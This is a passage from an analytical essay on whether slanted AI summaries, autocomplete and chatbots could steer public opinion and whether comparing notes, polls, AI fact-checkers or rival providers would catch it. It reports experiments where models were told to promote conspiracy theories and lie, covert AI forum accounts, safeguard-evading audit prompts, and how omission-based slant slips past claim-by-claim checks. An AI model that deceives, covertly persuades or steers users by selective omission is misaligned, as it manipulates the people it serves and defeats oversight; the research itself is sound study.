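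The trial also differs from systematic steering because its chatbot opposed each person's own view, arguing for the policy with opponents and against it with supporters. If the two groups were equally large and equally easy to persuade, their shifts would cancel out, and a poll of everyone would show no change. A company that wanted to defeat the policy would argue against it with everyone, including opponents who already accepted those arguments. The trial did not test this approach, so the one-point figure is only a rough guide to its effect.

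The type of slant probably also matters. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models moved people's opinions when researchers told them to argue for a side, but their default political lean had no measurable effect when they only gave information. Autocomplete may be more worrying because it acts while someone is forming a sentence about the issue. A tenant drafting a letter to her representative about the housing bill is more like a participant in Williams-Ceci's experiments than like the average chatbot user in the field trial.

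### What comparing notes can reveal

Two readers might find a problem by comparing their summaries, even if no reader could find one in her own. Suppose the housing bill would cover 100,000 homes, and a tenant and a landlord each ask an AI system how many homes it would cover.

| | Tenant is told | Landlord is told | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slant | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
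| Personalised slant | 50,000 | 150,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Uniform slant | 150,000 | 150,000 | 0 | 150,000 |

The two of them would notice a personalised slant as soon as they talked. But if the slant were uniform, they would agree whether or not the figure was slanted, so by Titelbaum's principle their agreement would give them no reason to trust it.

The same thing can be written as a sum. What each reader hears is the truth, plus the slant in her version, plus some random error:

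heard₁ − heard₂ = (slant₁ − slant₂) + (error₁ − error₂)

When two readers compare their accounts, they see only where the accounts differ. Any slant that both readers share cancels out of that difference, as does the truth. Adding more readers does not help, because averaging their accounts reduces only the random errors.

People who compare notes may still miss a slant, because they often talk to others in a similar position. If a system gave tenants one figure and landlords another, a tenant could ask ten neighbours who also rent and hear the same figure from all of them. A chatbot also phrases its answer differently each time, so two friends may mistake two summaries from the same model for independent accounts.

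Continued disagreement doesn't reliably show that there is no slant, either. If every reader's opinion of the bill moved a little in the same direction, supporters and opponents would still argue, and the debate would look much the same. To notice the shift, somebody would need to know what readers thought before or what people who don't use the system think. Non-users are easiest to find while only some people use the system, so a slant may be easier to catch when a tool is new than when everyone relies on it.

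The trial with the 50 analysts can help estimate how much agreement a shared model could create. Suppose two analysts each follow their agent's lean 86% of the time, independently of each other. If both agents lean the same way, the analysts will make the same choice about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). If a separate coin flip sets each agent's lean, as in the trial, they will agree only 50% of the time. Moving both analysts to one model with a fixed lean would therefore raise their agreement by 26 percentage points without adding any evidence. IT之家 reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues warned of this kind of false consensus among teams that use the same model.

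People could learn more by comparing their reasons than by comparing their conclusions. Two analysts who justify a choice in nearly identical words have probably drawn on the same source, as many participants in that trial had. They would then have reason to count their agreement as roughly one opinion, though the similar wording would not show that the source was slanted.

People also have to share a belief before anyone else can question it. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a model that debunked a conspiracy theory had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while a model that promoted one had little effect. This is encouraging because false beliefs may spread less, but it also means that friends might have fewer chances to correct a belief that someone picked up from a chatbot in private.

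### People who know the original

Comparing notes can catch a uniform slant if someone has knowledge that did not come through the AI system. One such person can be more useful than many readers who all used the same tool. A legislator who wrote a housing bill knows which homes it covers, and a witness to a protest knows whether it was violent. A news organisation knows what its own headline was, which is how the BBC came to complain about Apple's AI summaries.

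People with firsthand knowledge of a subject can help expose a slant only if they see what the AI said about it. People can read what a newspaper says about them and object, but a chatbot's answer usually goes to one user, so a legislator may never learn that thousands of people have received a wrong account of her bill. She is also more likely to object to a false statement about the bill than to an accurate summary that leaves out its main benefit. And each author or witness sees only her own case, so someone would have to collect many complaints to discover that the errors and omissions all favor the same side.

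Autocomplete weakens this protection because the writer never produces a complete original. To deal with this, Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he turns to AI, which gives him a small private record for comparison. He could not tell from that record whether his thoughts had already come from something an AI system wrote.

### Is real-world AI persuasion missing or hard to see?

Sceptics can fairly ask why the effects of AI persuasion aren't visible by now, if anyone can buy it and it works as well as studies suggest. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

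In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for AI persuasion and found very little. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got a reply from 1.7% of them. Foreign influence operations have done badly too. OpenAI's first report on operations using its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

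Tadepalli's explanation is that participants in an experiment have already agreed to pay attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that getting people's attention is the harder part. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the price of reaching people is included, which is only moderately cheaper than the $100 for traditional campaigning.

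This is good evidence that messages from strangers are easy to ignore. It applies less to an assistant that people already consult, whose owner pays nothing extra to reach them. Tadepalli deliberately leaves out one such case, an AI system that controls what a platform recommends.

The polling argument is weaker than it looks, because an advertisement that changed minds in September would have affected both the October polls and the result. Only a late swing would appear as a gap between them. Even then, a four-point error in the other direction could easily hide a one-point gain, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements.

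The influence operations that investigators catch are also a biased sample, because they may be the clumsier ones. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses an experiment in which 34 covert AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments in a real online forum over four months, many of them tailored to the person they were answering. Moderators and users objected only after the experiment was over. It shows that covert AI activity can go on in public for months without being stopped, though not that the comments persuaded anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) makes a similar point in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), which says that known cases illustrate the risks but don't show how effective the influence is.

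The sceptics' best evidence is probably the eight-week trial, because it had a comparison group and could detect a very small shift. It makes large effects from occasional covert argument in a chatbot look unlikely, but it did not test search summaries, writing suggestions and fact-checks all leaning the same way.

Existing instruments would probably detect a large effect of that kind. If support for rent control fell by ten points in a year, ordinary polls would show the fall but not its cause. A one-point fall would be smaller than the sampling error of a typical poll, and detecting it reliably would take far larger samples. A shift that small could still matter, since Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 people's votes in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election.

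## Can fact-checking done with AI catch a slant in other AI output?

Polls can reveal steering only after opinions have moved. Fact-checkers examine the text itself, so they could catch a slanted summary on the day it appears, and with AI they can check far more text than people could alone. But passing a check is good evidence that a text isn't slanted only if the check rarely passes slanted text.

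### Where a slant could enter

Suppose an AI summary claims that the housing bill would slow construction, and a fact-checker uses AI to test this claim. A person or an AI has to choose the claim, search for evidence, judge the claim against it, and write up the result.

A tool that scans thousands of texts for doubtful claims might flag arguments for rent control more readily than arguments against it. Even if every fact-check that followed were accurate, readers would see one side corrected more often.

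The search for evidence can also be slanted. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied a system in which a language model writes a sample fact-check and the software then searches for real documents that resemble it. They told the model to write samples that supported the claim, refuted it or stayed neutral. About half of the evidence retrieved was unique to each version. The final verdicts stayed fairly stable, so a slanted search does not always change the verdict, but a reader who followed the links would have seen quite different evidence. The model also sometimes refused to write a supporting sample for a claim it treated as false, which biased the search towards refutation even though no one had asked for that.

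Chatbots then use only some of what they find. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that in real use they cited between 1.7% and 34% of the pages their searches returned, depending on the service, and that they preferred highly ranked websites. That preference probably keeps out some propaganda, but it could also keep out a tenants' group with good local figures.

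When a checker judges a claim, the verdict depends a lot on how much evidence it requires. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, describe a claim that two named men got eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. A small model accepted the claim, while two larger ones answered that there was not enough information. Either standard is defensible, but a checker that applied the loose one to claims against the housing bill and the strict one to claims in its favour would be slanted even if it never misread a document.

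Using AI to write up a fact-check can change the message again. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), researchers asked models to improve people's social media posts while keeping the meaning. One of Google's open models moved the posts towards the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared aids for people checking AI answers and found that AI explanations made them rely more on the answers and catch fewer of the wrong ones. Passages retrieved from the source document saved time with less of this harm, so a fact-check that quotes its evidence is probably safer than one that only explains its verdict.

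Readers may also be less suspicious of a fact-check that relies on AI. The University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online* reports Moon and Kahlor's finding that people judged a fact-check of a political story with less partisan bias when it cited AI rather than human scientists as its source. This helps when the checker is sound, but partisan readers may also accept a slanted AI fact-check that they would have questioned from a human.

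### How well AI checks false claims

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is the most useful recent test of AI on false news. NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, and used 15 false stories that China, Iran and Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July, they put these 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

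An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere, and reached the right conclusion. On average, the chatbots met this standard about three quarters of the time. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's debunked most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions, and Bing showed one for fewer than half.

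NPR also compared the AI tools with ordinary search links. It counted a page of links as a failure only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood, which is a generous standard because a reader could still click on a link that repeated it. Chatbots left the falsehood entirely unchallenged less often than pages of links failed by this standard, while AI summaries failed more often than the links. Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use.

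NewsGuard's human researchers had established which stories were false, so the scores do not depend on the chatbots' own judgement. Human work may also have helped the chatbots, if they found published reports debunking the stories. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. In one failure involving a bad source, Meta AI attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not hint at any doubt until the sixth paragraph.

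The result does not show a big improvement on 2025, because it is not comparable with that year's scores. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier, but that audit also used malicious prompts designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

Unlike NPR's falsehoods, which came from governments, those in the experiments by Costello and colleagues came from AI. The researchers told models to argue for conspiracy theories and, in most of the experiments, allowed them to lie. Another AI system with web access then rated the models' claims. It rated 22.8% of the checkable claims from a standard version of GPT-4o as false when that model promoted a conspiracy, and 4.5% when it debunked one. An AI checker can therefore catch a good deal of lying by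 another AI.

Corrections by AI also worked. In the first experiment, talking to a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in the conspiracy by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. Participants then learned that the model had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about six points below its starting level. The researchers already knew who had heard falsehoods and what to correct, so the copy did not need to be independent of the model it was correcting.

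### Does it help to add more AI checkers?

If one AI checker misses something, an obvious remedy is to add more and have them check each other. Pavlíček and colleagues tested several ways of doing this on 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already judged. For each claim, every procedure got the same packet of evidence, mixed with passages about other claims, and could not search for more. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, conflicting evidence and not enough information.

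In the most elaborate procedure, a "Tribunal", two AI roles proposed quotations for or against the claim, and ordinary software confirmed that the quotations were in the packet. An AI auditor then read each quotation without knowing which side had offered it or what it was supposed to show. Software worked out the verdict from the quotations the auditor accepted.

| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
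|---|---|
| Small model, asked once | 186 |
| Larger model of the same family, asked once | 156 |
| Small model, majority of five answers | 196 |
| Tribunal, six combinations of models | 153–164 |
| Small model, overruled when a Tribunal of the same model reached a verdict | 195 |

The Tribunals did badly on their own mainly because they abstained on almost half of the claims. When they did give a verdict, they were right 77% to 81% of the time. Using a Tribunal to overrule a single model improved that model's score by 3 to 10 percentage points, but it also replaced 4% to 5% of the model's correct verdicts with wrong ones. Asking the small model five times did just as well at a similar cost.

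Results from Pavlíček and colleagues show no sign that an auditor from another company's model family catches more errors than one from the same family. On claims that the larger model had got wrong on its own and on which a Tribunal reached a verdict, the Tribunal was wrong on 24 of 52 with a same-family auditor and 32 of 59 with an auditor from another family. The difference could be chance. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, which limits what any second opinion can add.

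The choice of auditor mattered far more than the choice of models to propose evidence. Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same verdict on 85% to 95% of claims, even when different models supplied the quotations. So anyone who could slant the auditor could probably slant the verdicts, and unslanted models in the other roles would do little to prevent it. A majority vote has a similar weakness, because it can't remove a slant that all five answers share.

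These were small, compressed models, and the researchers developed the instructions on the smallest one, so stronger systems may well do better. The results on conflicting evidence are still worrying. For 45 of the claims, the right verdict was that the evidence conflicted. The smallest model recognised seven of them, the three larger models recognised one, one and none, and no Tribunal recognised any. A checker that cannot tell when evidence conflicts would have trouble noticing a summary that presents only one side.

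### Do AI systems favour AI-written text?

A checker could also be biased towards the kind of text it checks. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) reported that language models tend to prefer text written by language models over text written by people. In the later, published version, five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film. Depending on the model, they picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges picked them only 36% of the time. Better writing is therefore unlikely to explain the models' preference, at least if people judge the quality.

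Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the data to test whether each model also favoured its own prose over other models'. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance, and it is unlikely to exceed about four points. If the same holds for fact-checking, checking with a rival's model instead would not remove the advantage of AI-written text.

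Earlier research suggested that AI judges favour their own answers. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took cases where a judge had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer. The judge chose the substitute almost as often as it had chosen its own. They estimated that about 90% of the apparent self-preference came from judges being unsure on hard questions, though some bias remained.

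Some search software prefers AI-written text. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers, the programs that find passages to match a question, on 14 collections where human passages had AI-written counterparts with the same meaning. The five retrievers trained mainly on examples that people had labelled as relevant favoured the AI versions in almost every collection. Results for the other eight were mixed. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found that one retriever preferred human text before it was trained on a standard set of labelled examples, and AI text afterwards.

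Developers can therefore reduce the bias, which is not inherent to AI search. Huang and colleagues reduced it by balancing the style of the training examples and, separately, by adjusting a retriever that had already been trained.

AI-written sources are common in live services but don't dominate. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The detector Pangram classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. About half of new web articles are mainly AI-written, so this figure doesn't suggest a strong preference for AI-written sources, though the comparison is rough because the services also cite older pages and official sites. AI authorship doesn't make a source slanted, but such a preference would matter if much of the AI-written text leaned the same way, because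 the search would then bring that slant into the evidence.

### When every sentence is true

Suppose the AI summary of the housing bill reads as follows, and all four sentences are accurate.

> The bill would cap yearly rent increases at 5%. A neighbouring city adopted the same cap in 2022. Over the following year, developers there started 12% fewer rental homes. Two large builders say they will review their plans if the bill passes.

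A fact-checker who looks up each sentence will find no false claim in the summary. Yet many readers would conclude from it that the bill would slow construction, although that claim appears nowhere in the text. The summary leaves out that construction fell by 14% over the same year in nearby cities with no cap, and that the bill exempts new buildings for their first 15 years. With those facts included, the neighbouring city's experience gives little reason to think a cap slows building.

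Experiments by Costello and colleagues show that this technique can work. In one, they told GPT-4o to promote conspiracies using only accurate arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Claims rated false when promoting | Claims rated false when debunking | Rise in belief from promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 11.8% | 13.6 points |
| Standard | 22.8% | 4.5% | 11.9 points |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 5.9% | 4.0% | 4.6 points |

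The rule removed most of the effect, partly because the model refused to argue for the conspiracy in about 15% of conversations. So fact-checking that forces an AI system to stop lying would be useful. But the model still moved people towards believing theories that were nearly all false, and its claims looked much like those of an honest debunker.

By a rough calculation, a claim-by-claim check would then reveal little. Each conversation contained about 12 checkable claims. If errors were spread independently, a checker would find at least one false claim in 96% of the standard model's misleading conversations and 42% of its honest ones. Under the accuracy rule, the figures would be 52% and 39%, so finding an error would barely help to tell misleading conversations from honest ones.

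This kind of steering may also work better on rent control than on conspiracy theories. Few facts support a false conspiracy theory, but many support each side of a contested policy. A system that had to be accurate might therefore lose less of its influence over people's views on rent control.

Researchers are trying to build tools that detect omissions. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) presents a method that compares an article with related material and tries to write out the missing fact. The task is still difficult. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested openly available models on news previews that misled by leaving out context, and the models often failed to compare the preview with the full story. Even a good tool needs a source for the missing fact. If a search with the same slant supplies the related material, the 14% fall in other cities could be missing from both the summary and the evidence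 used to check it.

One lopsided summary proves little, because every summary leaves things out. Suppose a bill has ten relevant facts, five in its favour and five against, and a summary has room for four. If a summariser picked facts at random, about 26 of every 100 summaries of such bills would include at least three unfavourable facts and so look slanted against the bill. If 60 did, chance would be a very hard explanation to defend. For this test, somebody other than the suspect model has to list the facts and decide which side each one favours.

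### Which kinds of steering would it expose?

AI fact-checking is most likely to expose steering that depends on false statements about well-documented matters. A company that told its chatbot to invent figures about rent control would risk being caught, because anyone could use another company's model to check the answers against published records.

The protection is weaker where someone has also influenced the records. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence chatbots' answers rather than persuade readers directly. The protection also depends on language. NPR's questions were all in English, but in an earlier NewsGuard audit, *AI Misinformation Monitor* (2025), Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues found that leading chatbots gave false information or no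 real answer more than half the time in Russian and in Chinese. People whose media is heavily controlled may therefore get the least help from AI fact-checking.

Checking claims one at a time will usually miss steering by selection, whether the selection is in what a summary includes or in which claims get checked. Better fact-checking could even make selection more attractive, since a company or government that wanted to avoid getting caught would have good reason to leave facts out instead of lying. Accidental slants may often come from omission too. When a summary passes an AI fact-check, its readers can be more confident about its figures, but they have learned much less about whether it is balanced.

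## Do several AI providers amount to several independent checks?

A reader who doubts one company's summary of the housing bill can easily ask other companies' chatbots whether it is fair. If three chatbots from three companies all say yes, how strongly their agreement supports the summary depends on why they agree.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a similar problem in 2001. A novice who hears two experts disagree, and cannot judge the question herself, might count how many other experts take each side. Goldman objected that one of the two may be a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However many followers he has, their agreement gives the novice no new evidence, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong.

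In terms of probability, once the novice knows that expert X believes a claim, learning that Y also believes it is further evidence only if

P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is true) > P(Y believes it | X believes it and it is false)

For a blind follower, both sides equal 1. If Y instead agrees with X 80% of the time, whether or not X is right, both sides equal 0.8 and Y's agreement still adds nothing. The same can happen if X and Y never speak but both repeat a third party. This last case is the closest parallel to AI, since chatbots from different companies don't normally consult each other but may have learned from the same text.

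Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey has objected that a follower who first checks that the leader is reliable does add some evidence. Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (not the Barnett of the knights and knaves), answers that the value of agreement depends on whether you could have predicted it. If you were certain in advance that twenty people would agree, their shared belief is worth only as much as one person's.

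Barnett gives the example of a woman who judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of people judge it by their strut. Each method is right 90% of the time. If she says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, a bystander should think both answers equally likely. By the same reasoning, a million people who got the same answer from one model should count as about one opinion.

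### Counting checks that share mistakes

Models from different companies are neither copies of one another nor fully independent. To allow for partial dependence, statisticians calculate an *effective number of checks*, which is how many fully independent checks a set of partly dependent ones is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of checkers and r is the average correlation between their errors. r is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The effective number is how many independent checkers would give an equally precise average. The formula follows because the average of n independent errors has 1/n of the variance of a single error, while the average of n correlated errors has (1 + (n − 1)r)/n of that variance.

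| Error correlation (r) | Three checkers are worth | Any number of checkers is worth at most | Chance of slant after three passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | no limit | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.4% |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.3% |

As the number of checkers grows, the effective number of independent checkers approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between them, so a thousand checkers with a correlation of 0.2 are worth no more than five independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits for information sources in general and called them "remarkably low".

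The last column uses the earlier example, in which 10% of summaries are slanted and a good check passes 20% of slanted summaries and 95% of clean ones. The three checkers are assumed to reach a single joint verdict on a share r of the summaries and to judge the rest independently. If the checkers are fully independent and all three pass a summary, the chance that it is slanted is about 1 in 1,000. At a correlation of r = 0.56, the chance is about 14 in 1,000, which is closer to the 23 in 1,000 after one check.

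The effective number can miss a slant that is the same everywhere, because correlation measures only whether errors rise and fall together around each checker's own average. Suppose three models all overstate the cost of every housing bill by 10%, and their other errors are independent. The formula would count them as three independent checks, but averaging their estimates would not reduce the 10% overstatement. If the models shared a slant on only some topics, the correlation across a mix of topics would rise, because they would all be wrong in the same direction on those topics.

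### How often do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, tested mostly on questions with ten options, the figures were 42% and about 13%. However, some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as models.

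More accurate models, which people would most want as a second opinion, tended to make more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Among the 71 models, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by about two percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised it by more than five.

Kim and colleagues also found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Consulting both would therefore have provided little more of a check than consulting one.

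Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often AI judges fail on the same items. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation of the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

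Choosing only one model from each family did not help, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. That comparison probably favors people, because the simulated panels drew their answers from the same labels whose majority defined the correct answer.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models. Its main panel used five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with two sets of instructions each. The ten resulting judges had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, choosing the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

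The leading models and the small ones shared few mistakes (the correlation was 0.07), so adding five small judges to a panel of six leading models doubled its effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok. Someone looking for a slant might still want to include the small models, because a less accurate judge that makes different mistakes can catch a slant that three very accurate but similar judges would miss.

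### Spiro's three forecasting studies

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports an even higher correlation. He took 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro how likely each event was. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. It was 0.78 without the 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concluded that the three models were in effect a single oracle with some noise.

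Some of this correlation comes from the measure itself. All the errors on a question subtract the same outcome, so when an event surprises everyone, every error jumps in the same direction. Suppose three forecasters pick probabilities between 0% and 100% at random, for events of which half happen. Their forecasts have nothing in common, but their errors would still correlate at 0.75. (The variance is 0.25 for the outcomes and 0.083 for the forecasts, and 0.25 ÷ 0.333 = 0.75.)

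Skilled forecasters would have the same problem. If several gave an average of 65% to events that happen and 35% to events that don't, with independent variation of 20 points (one standard deviation) around those averages, they would be about as accurate as Claude was in Spiro's test, and their errors would again correlate at about 0.75. If their forecasts varied by 30 points but were just as accurate overall, the correlation would be about 0.45. The shared outcome could therefore explain nearly all of Spiro's 0.77 correlation or only a little over half.

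Spiro contrasts the 0.77 correlation with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. A fair comparison would calculate both from the same questions in the same way. The effective number of 1.2 is still right in that averaging the three models would improve their accuracy very little. But independent experts facing unpredictable events might gain just as little from averaging, so the number is poor evidence that the companies' models share a bias.

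Better evidence is that all three models overestimated how likely events were to happen, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. The correlation does not capture this bias. Averaging the three models' forecasts would still leave an overestimate of about 11 points.

Spiro's second study tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, it compared the Metaculus community's last forecast before that month with its first from February 2023 or later. The community had moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But it had also moved towards what eventually happened, which good forecasters would do without AI. After allowing for this, the remaining movement was about 2% of the distance to the models' forecasts and could easily have been due to chance.

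This does not show that AI had no influence. The study had only 23% power, so it would miss a real effect of that size more than three times out of four. It also looked for an effect very soon after the launch, when forecasters could have consulted an early ChatGPT but none of the models Spiro tested. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than those models, so they had less reason than most people to defer to AI.

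The third study compared errors across five topics, including technology and geopolitics. Before ChatGPT's release, the direction and size of the community's errors varied by topic much as the models' did (a correlation of 0.87), but afterwards they did not (−0.28). Spiro infers that the models inherited existing human biases from their training data. This is plausible, but each correlation is based on five data points, neither was statistically significant, and only 60 questions came from the later period.

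The models Spiro tested are now several generations old. Hossain and colleagues' figure of 0.56 is probably a better guide to current models, although it has its own problems.

### Why the figures differ

| Study | Checkers | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, small models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
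| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

These studies used different tasks and different definitions of shared error. Spiro's measure of error includes how surprising the outcome was, whereas the judging studies measure whether models fail on the same items. Kim and colleagues' 60% is not a correlation, so it cannot be used in the formula.

How closely models' errors correlate also depends on how strong the models are. Weak models make many mistakes of their own, while strong ones fail mainly on a few difficult or peculiar items, some of which may be marked against a wrong answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of items, and three excellent models each make real mistakes on 3%, independently of one another. All three would score about 92%, and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.59, mainly because they would all be right where the key was wrong. That is close to what Hossain and colleagues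 found for the three leading models.

Nobody has shown that their answer key was that bad. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the key barely changed the correlation among the small models, but those models already made so many errors that a few more would hardly matter. On another dataset, about answer safety, the leading models disagreed with the reference labels 29% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.60. The models may share a bias about safety, or a defensible view that the labels don't reflect. The same uncertainty would arise if three chatbots all disagreed with a human expert about rent control.

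In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict which models would fail together. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to compare the responses. Two texts that share many patterns take up less space when the program compresses them together. Pairs of models with less in common by this measure gave the same wrong answers less often on each of ten tests.

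The relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.216, so the method could not show that two models are independent. But anyone can use it to compare models' responses without knowing the right answers, so people who disagree about whether a summary is slanted could still agree on how similar the models judging it are.

Researchers suspect several causes of shared errors. AI companies train on much of the same public internet, so their models may pick up the same mistakes and framings. The companies also tune their models with similar methods. Some developers may also train on other models' output, which could explain why text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 are so similar. If so, one company's deliberate slant might reach a rival's model without the rival knowing.

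Nobody has separated these causes convincingly. Hossain and colleagues applied one form of tuning to three small models and found slightly less correlation afterwards, but the test was too limited to rule out tuning in general as a cause. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. It lists shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters as possible causes, but its data could not separate them.

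### Steering by one company and a slant they all share

Rival models can help people notice steering even when the models' errors are highly correlated on average. Two models might make the same mistakes on exam questions but describe rent control differently if only one company had told its model to oppose the policy. A reader who asked both would notice the difference. Comparing their answers would not reveal a slant that all the companies' models shared.

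Censorship in China offers the best real test. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four models from China and five from elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of them, while the others refused no more than 3%. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. Anyone who asked a foreign model the same question would probably have found out that this was false.

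The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so differences in technology alone can't explain it. Pan and Xu say they have not proved that regulation caused the refusals. But Chinese rules require all AI companies to restrict political content, so several Chinese providers may amount to one check on the topics that matter most to the government. ChatGLM, the model with the lowest refusal rate, predated those rules, which took effect in August 2023, but a single model is weak evidence.

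Refusals are easy to spot, but a company can also change what an answer emphasises. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek returned an error or an empty response on only 12 of 646 sensitive topics. On political topics, it often used critical language in its displayed reasoning but official framing in the answer that followed. A reader could use a foreign model to find what was missing, but only if she already suspected an omission.

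A refusal could also reflect general caution about politics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested this with 50 factually grounded claims critical of China. Ten of the 19 models treated these claims much like any other political topic. Political censorship explained part of the low compliance of models from two Chinese developers. Even similar refusals can have different reasons. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), DeepSeek often refused sensitive Chinese topics. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged these topics more than any other category, but most often for violence.

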